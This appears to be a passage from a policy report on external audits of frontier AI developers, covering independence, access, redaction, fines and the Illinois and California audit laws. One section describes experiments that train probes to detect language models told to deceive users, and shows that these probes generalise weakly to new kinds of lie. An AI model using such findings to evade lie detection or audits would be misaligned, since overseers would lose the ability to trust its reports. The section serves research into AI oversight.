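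A developer may want to buy its assessor. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire valued its independence or expected to be worth more. But a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Developers have reason to be careful about which assessors they let in, because an assessor who works inside several rival companies learns secrets from all of them, and a hacker who broke into the assessor's systems could steal them all at once. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. Requiring assessors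 to use company laptops on site reduces the risk of a leak, but it also lets the developer see more of how they work.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers respond to what outsiders find. It examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

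The researchers classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the developer. A response counted only if it was a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the developer credited the finding for it.

Developers may have fixed some of the other 86% of serious findings without saying so, or announced a fix without naming the outsiders who prompted it. If they had dealt with half of those 154 findings in either way, the true response rate would be about 57% rather than 14%. The study therefore gives a low estimate of how often developers act, and it shows how seldom outsiders can confirm that they did.

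METR and Redwood, which carried out the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, left the company in August and so could not vouch for its repairs in October. An embedded assessor who stays longer, or has the right to return, could repeat the original test and report whether the weakness is still there.

Governments rarely forced a response either. The Belfer Center's researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

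## Rules for AI audits: who appoints, who pays, how long, and what follows a bad report

METR and Apollo work inside AI developers with the developers' consent, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

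The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, much like those OpenAI and Anthropic already have. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out.

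California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 2028 which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", a title for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. According to its official digest, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers.

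| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Both enacted; criteria for auditors due by 2028, register by 2029 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | No (SB 813) |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result (SB 813) |
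| How much time does the auditor get? | No minimum | No minimum (SB 813) |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary | No guarantee (SB 813) |
| Who sees the report? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The audited company receives it (AB 1405) |
| What follows a failure? | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | An auditor can lose its official status; SB 813 sets no penalty for developers |

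### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York act as built on the same template as the Illinois and California safety laws, so developers face similar duties to publish their frameworks in all three states. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

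The European code of practice is the only one of these instruments known to suggest a number of days. It suggests 20 working days for most evaluations of the most serious risks, but developers choose whether to sign it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, is also voluntary, so a signatory that dismissed its assessor would break its promise without breaking any law.

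A bill in Congress and a draft bill would set federal rules for AI audits. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House on 23 July 2026 and would require audits of frontier developers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 25 November. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal government would license and oversee auditors, and large developers would hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of licensed verifiers would work.

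A federal law could replace much of what Illinois requires. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state has approved, but only if that law requires audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as those in the act. This saves companies from undergoing two similar audits and makes it harder for them to use a weaker federal rule to avoid the Illinois audit.

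### The developer still chooses and pays

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, so an auditor can't own shares in its client. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have.

An auditor can still hope to be rehired, because an Illinois developer chooses an auditor every year. The act does not require developers to rotate auditors or sign multi-year contracts. It also lets developers choose their own auditors, rather than assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, or having an independent audit committee appoint them, as at listed companies.

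California's SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at "reasonable market rates", presumably to stop a developer from buying favour with a generous fee. But the market rate can be too low to pay for a thorough audit, as it often was in Gujarat. If AI developers shop for the cheapest acceptable audit, the market rate will reflect the price of that audit.

California also weakened its rule on auditors' careers. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the enacted version mentions neither ban. The enacted version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit, and to conduct an audit if a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That last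 test may cover a recent employee, but someone would have to apply it case by case. An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year may be as lenient as one who is already negotiating for a job there.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes ways to separate auditors from the developers they audit. It calls for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the two, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent research into payment models that would make auditors less dependent on developers. Because it does not choose a model, its criticism of the current system is more convincing than its account of what should replace that system.

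### Access without a clock

The Illinois act lets an auditor see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. This is a considerable improvement over having to rely on documents the developer selected. The act does not specify whether "materials" include use of the models themselves or the computing power needed to test them.

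The developer can also control how the auditor works, by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and by restricting copying and even note-taking. These limits make theft harder but slow the work. An auditor working from memory would cover even less in the same time than the Hugging Face investigators, who could use AI agents to help them read.

Because Illinois sets no minimum period, a developer could give full access for a week and still comply if the auditor was willing to sign. The requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards might prevent the worst cases, but established standards for financial audits do not specify how many days an auditor should spend looking for deception in an AI model.

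Auditors also learn from what employees tell them. The act protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a breach to the state, a federal authority, or certain colleagues, such as a manager with authority over them. The list does not include the outside auditor. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why that could matter. An employee who is unsure what they may tell the auditor can go to the attorney general instead, but that is a much bigger step than answering an auditor's question.

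### Who decides what the public reads

In October 2026, Reuters reported on a dispute over what outside reviewers of AI companies could make public. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets, while METR asked for timely publication and openness about redactions. Illinois gives each side part of what it wanted.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, even if the findings are bad. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Where possible, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

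The developer makes the redactions, and the act gives the auditor no right to object to them publicly. METR negotiated that right with Anthropic, so the voluntary agreement is stronger than the law in this respect. The state also receives a redacted copy. An attorney general who suspects that a developer has hidden an embarrassing finding as a trade secret cannot settle the question from that copy. The act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some of them.

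Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or redacted version of the audit report, and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A regulator with the full text could judge whether the redactions were justified without exposing secrets to competitors, which answers the strongest argument for keeping reports confidential.

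They answer companies that fear letting an auditor in at all by pointing out that businesses already share sensitive information with accountants, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Only a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI software could also summarise material that nobody outside the company is allowed to read, though this would need care because AI agents made mistakes in the Hugging Face review.

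AI companies have more to fear from a leak by an auditor than an accountant's clients do. An AI auditor may learn how to train a better model, while an accountant learns what a client earned, which is much less useful to a rival once the company has published its results. This is a reason for tight security and longer bans on auditors changing jobs, but not for letting the developer edit the report unchecked.

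### What a bad report costs

A developer in Illinois can be fined for having no audit, for making materially false statements about its safety measures and for failing to follow its own framework. The last of these strengthens the audit, because an auditor who documents a serious departure from the framework gives the attorney general evidence for a case. The act allows only the attorney general, not private citizens, to sue over a breach.

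The fines are small for companies of this size. At the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, $3 million is about two days' revenue. At $40 billion a year, roughly what The Business Times reported for OpenAI in August, it is about 40 minutes' revenue. The state could seek several fines for several violations, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fines. Still, the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain a month's sales by skipping a test.

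Nothing in the audit procedure delays a launch. A developer that released a model every 73 days, the interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would release five models between yearly audits. The auditor would examine how the company had treated models already in use. In the formula for audit quality, a yearly audit can raise P(find) and P(report), but it can affect P(stop) only if the developer fears the next report.

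The duty to follow a framework could also discourage developers from making exact promises. A developer that promises 20 days of testing and does 15 has broken its framework and may be fined, but one that promises "appropriate testing" and does five days has probably complied. The act lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so lawyers may advise companies to replace exact promises with vague ones. Anthropic's thresholds have already become looser in some respects without any law encouraging it.

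California considered rewarding developers instead. An early version of SB 813 would have given them a defence against injury or damage claims if an approved organisation had certified the model. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence and does not decide the case.

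The legal shield would have given developers a strong reason to seek voluntary audits, but also a reason to choose the most lenient approved auditor, much as drivers in New York gave their business to garages that passed their cars. Without the shield, California's system depends on developers wanting a recognised verifier's approval for other reasons.

For those reasons, Brundage and colleagues look to customers and insurers. They want governments to make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with stricter requirements for health and defence, and to clarify whether developers need insurance that covers AI risks. A developer with a bad report could then lose a contract or pay higher premiums even if no regulator acted. But larger rewards for a good report would also put more pressure on the auditor, so the independence rules would have to be stronger.

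### Four levels of assurance

A clean report from a hasty auditor can look identical to one from a thorough auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Higher levels take less on trust and cover the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. The levels run as follows:

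- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, as of January 2026, and would be the baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 adds more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

METR's position at Anthropic appears to have some features of AAL-2, because its staff can use internal tools and talk to employees. But AAL-2 applies to a particular audit with a stated scope, and access alone would not qualify an audit for it. An assessor who had this access but only two days to write a report would still have to take a great deal on trust.

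The levels also show that even a very good audit falls well short of proof. Until AAL-4 is possible, every clean report assumes to some degree that the company did not try to mislead the auditor. That assumption can fail in ordinary industries, as it did with Daihatsu's crash tests and the pollution readings in Gujarat.

The proposal would also require each audit report to list the conditions under which its findings hold, such as a particular version of the model and its safeguards. The findings would expire when those conditions changed. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, return after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. This approach fits AI development much better than the single yearly audit in Illinois, but it would take far more of auditors' time.

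Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments adopted it. Their experience is useful, but this conflict of interest could bias their view of how much auditing is needed. The paper says its contributors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

### How much access is enough

Disputes about auditors' access usually concern how much of a model's inner workings they can see. Access ranges from only sending the model questions and reading its answers to reading its hidden layers, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Goyal and colleagues point out that auditors also need data and computing power, and that more of one resource may make up for less of another.

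They did not prove a theorem. They propose a way to measure the trade-off by experiment:

1. Choose something to detect, such as lies, and a score for how well an auditor detects it.
2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job on cases where the researchers know the right answer.
3. Repeat this with different amounts of access, data and computing power, and test each probe on cases it has not seen.
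4. For each combination, keep the best score that any design of probe achieves.

In symbols:

P(a, n, c) = best score found with access a, n items of data and computing power c

All the combinations that give the same score form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If one combination on the curve has deep access and little data, and another has shallow access and plenty of data, an auditor could accept either. If adding data never changes the score, no amount of data will replace access. The true best score may be higher than P, because somebody may find a better way to use the same resources.

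Lie detection provides the clearest numbers. Goyal and colleagues used records of four language models. In some of the records, the models had been told to deceive the user. They scored the probe by how often it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the auditor has | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers | 0.90 |
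| 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Seeing a single hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than having 2,900 extra transcripts. The probe with many transcripts ranked the pair wrongly 10% of the time, the probe with a hidden layer 8%, and the probe with both 2%. A developer that refuses to show its model's hidden layers could offer thousands more transcripts and leave the auditor only slightly worse off. Seeing more layers added almost nothing on average, so an auditor might reasonably accept just one.

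How far extra data or computing power can make up for limited access depends on the audit task. To measure whether a simple model treats two groups of people differently, an auditor mostly needs more answers from it, because the difference lies in the answers. But Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who returned the model's response to a different question. Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Probes with access to the model's internals did better. An auditor who trusts the developer can therefore manage with less access than one who has to consider fraud.

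With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More data often made them slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because they learned quirks of the training examples. Auditors will rarely have labelled examples of exactly the lies they are looking for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a frontier developer. The fairness and fraud tests used small models with five inputs, and the four language models had at most 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues also plotted the level curves from the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the results for the same reason that choosing the best of 27 entries inflates a model's score on Chatbot Arena. The method could treat audit length as another resource, but Goyal and colleagues did not measure it.

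They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The Illinois law covers all three with the phrase "reasonably necessary". A flexible phrase will stay useful longer than a fixed number of transcripts, but if the auditor and the developer disagree about what it requires, the developer has the advantage because it holds the files and chooses next year's auditor.

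### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Audits can have large costs beyond the fee for professional time. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office on the senator's website, cites the Hugging Face review, which involved $400,000 worth of model use.

A $400,000 bill is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so developers large enough for the Illinois rule can afford it. A law could make the developer pay into a fund that the auditor controls, so that non-profit auditors don't have to rely on free model use.

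Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register. Illinois will charge its administrative costs proportionally to the large developers, rather than to taxpayers or small companies.

It is less clear who will do the audits. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or hired experts in frontier model safety, and there are few well-known groups of this kind. Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, but that is also California's deadline for deciding how to recognise a competent auditor, and its register of auditors may open a year later.

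Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. AB 1405 conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements and leaves the accountancy board to investigate complaints about them. Accountants have experience examining internal controls, which is much of what Illinois asks for, but they are less likely to know whether a test for deceptive behaviour measures what it is meant to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia, so that accountants could examine a company's management while specialists tested its models. They also propose a tiered accreditation scheme with separate endorsements for particular skills.

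Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded assessors with deep access and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Their lie-detection results suggest that outsiders with plenty of data could do useful work on some problems, which would divide the work among more people. For suspected fraud, many auditors who can see only the model's answers would be little better than one.

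### How an audit becomes box-ticking

The Illinois audit assesses a company largely against a framework the company wrote. A company could promise in its framework to test every new model for biological risks before release, but use a test so easy that it reveals nothing. An auditor could then accurately report that staff ran the test on time, recorded the result and told the right managers, even if the model was dangerous.

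California moved in a similar direction while drafting SB 813. One draft defined the relevant audits as checks on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version refers to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Controls are easier to audit consistently, and a regulator can more easily tell whether an auditor examined them. But elaborate procedures can confuse the employees who have to follow them, as Boeing's did.

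Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors test a company's claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, regulations and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of just confirming those the company had selected, and could widen the scope if they found something unexpected. They would also have to protect their criteria from gaming. An auditor free to choose the measures could say that the biological test was too easy, provided there was time to design a better one.

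The proposal also asks governments to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and companies, donors, investors and insurers would separately fund published assessments of audit quality. SB 813 includes part of this oversight by requiring the state to have procedures for suspending verifiers who misrepresent their work, fail to keep proper records or have conflicts of interest that impair their independence.

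To use those powers, the state would have to know what a verifier did. The annual reports that SB 813 requires from verifiers cover their standards, methods and funding, but not the results of individual audits. An official could read every report without learning that a verifier had approved a dangerous model after two days' work. A supervisor would need the right to examine auditors' own files, as PCAOB inspectors have, and staff who could tell a real test from one that a model was bound to pass.
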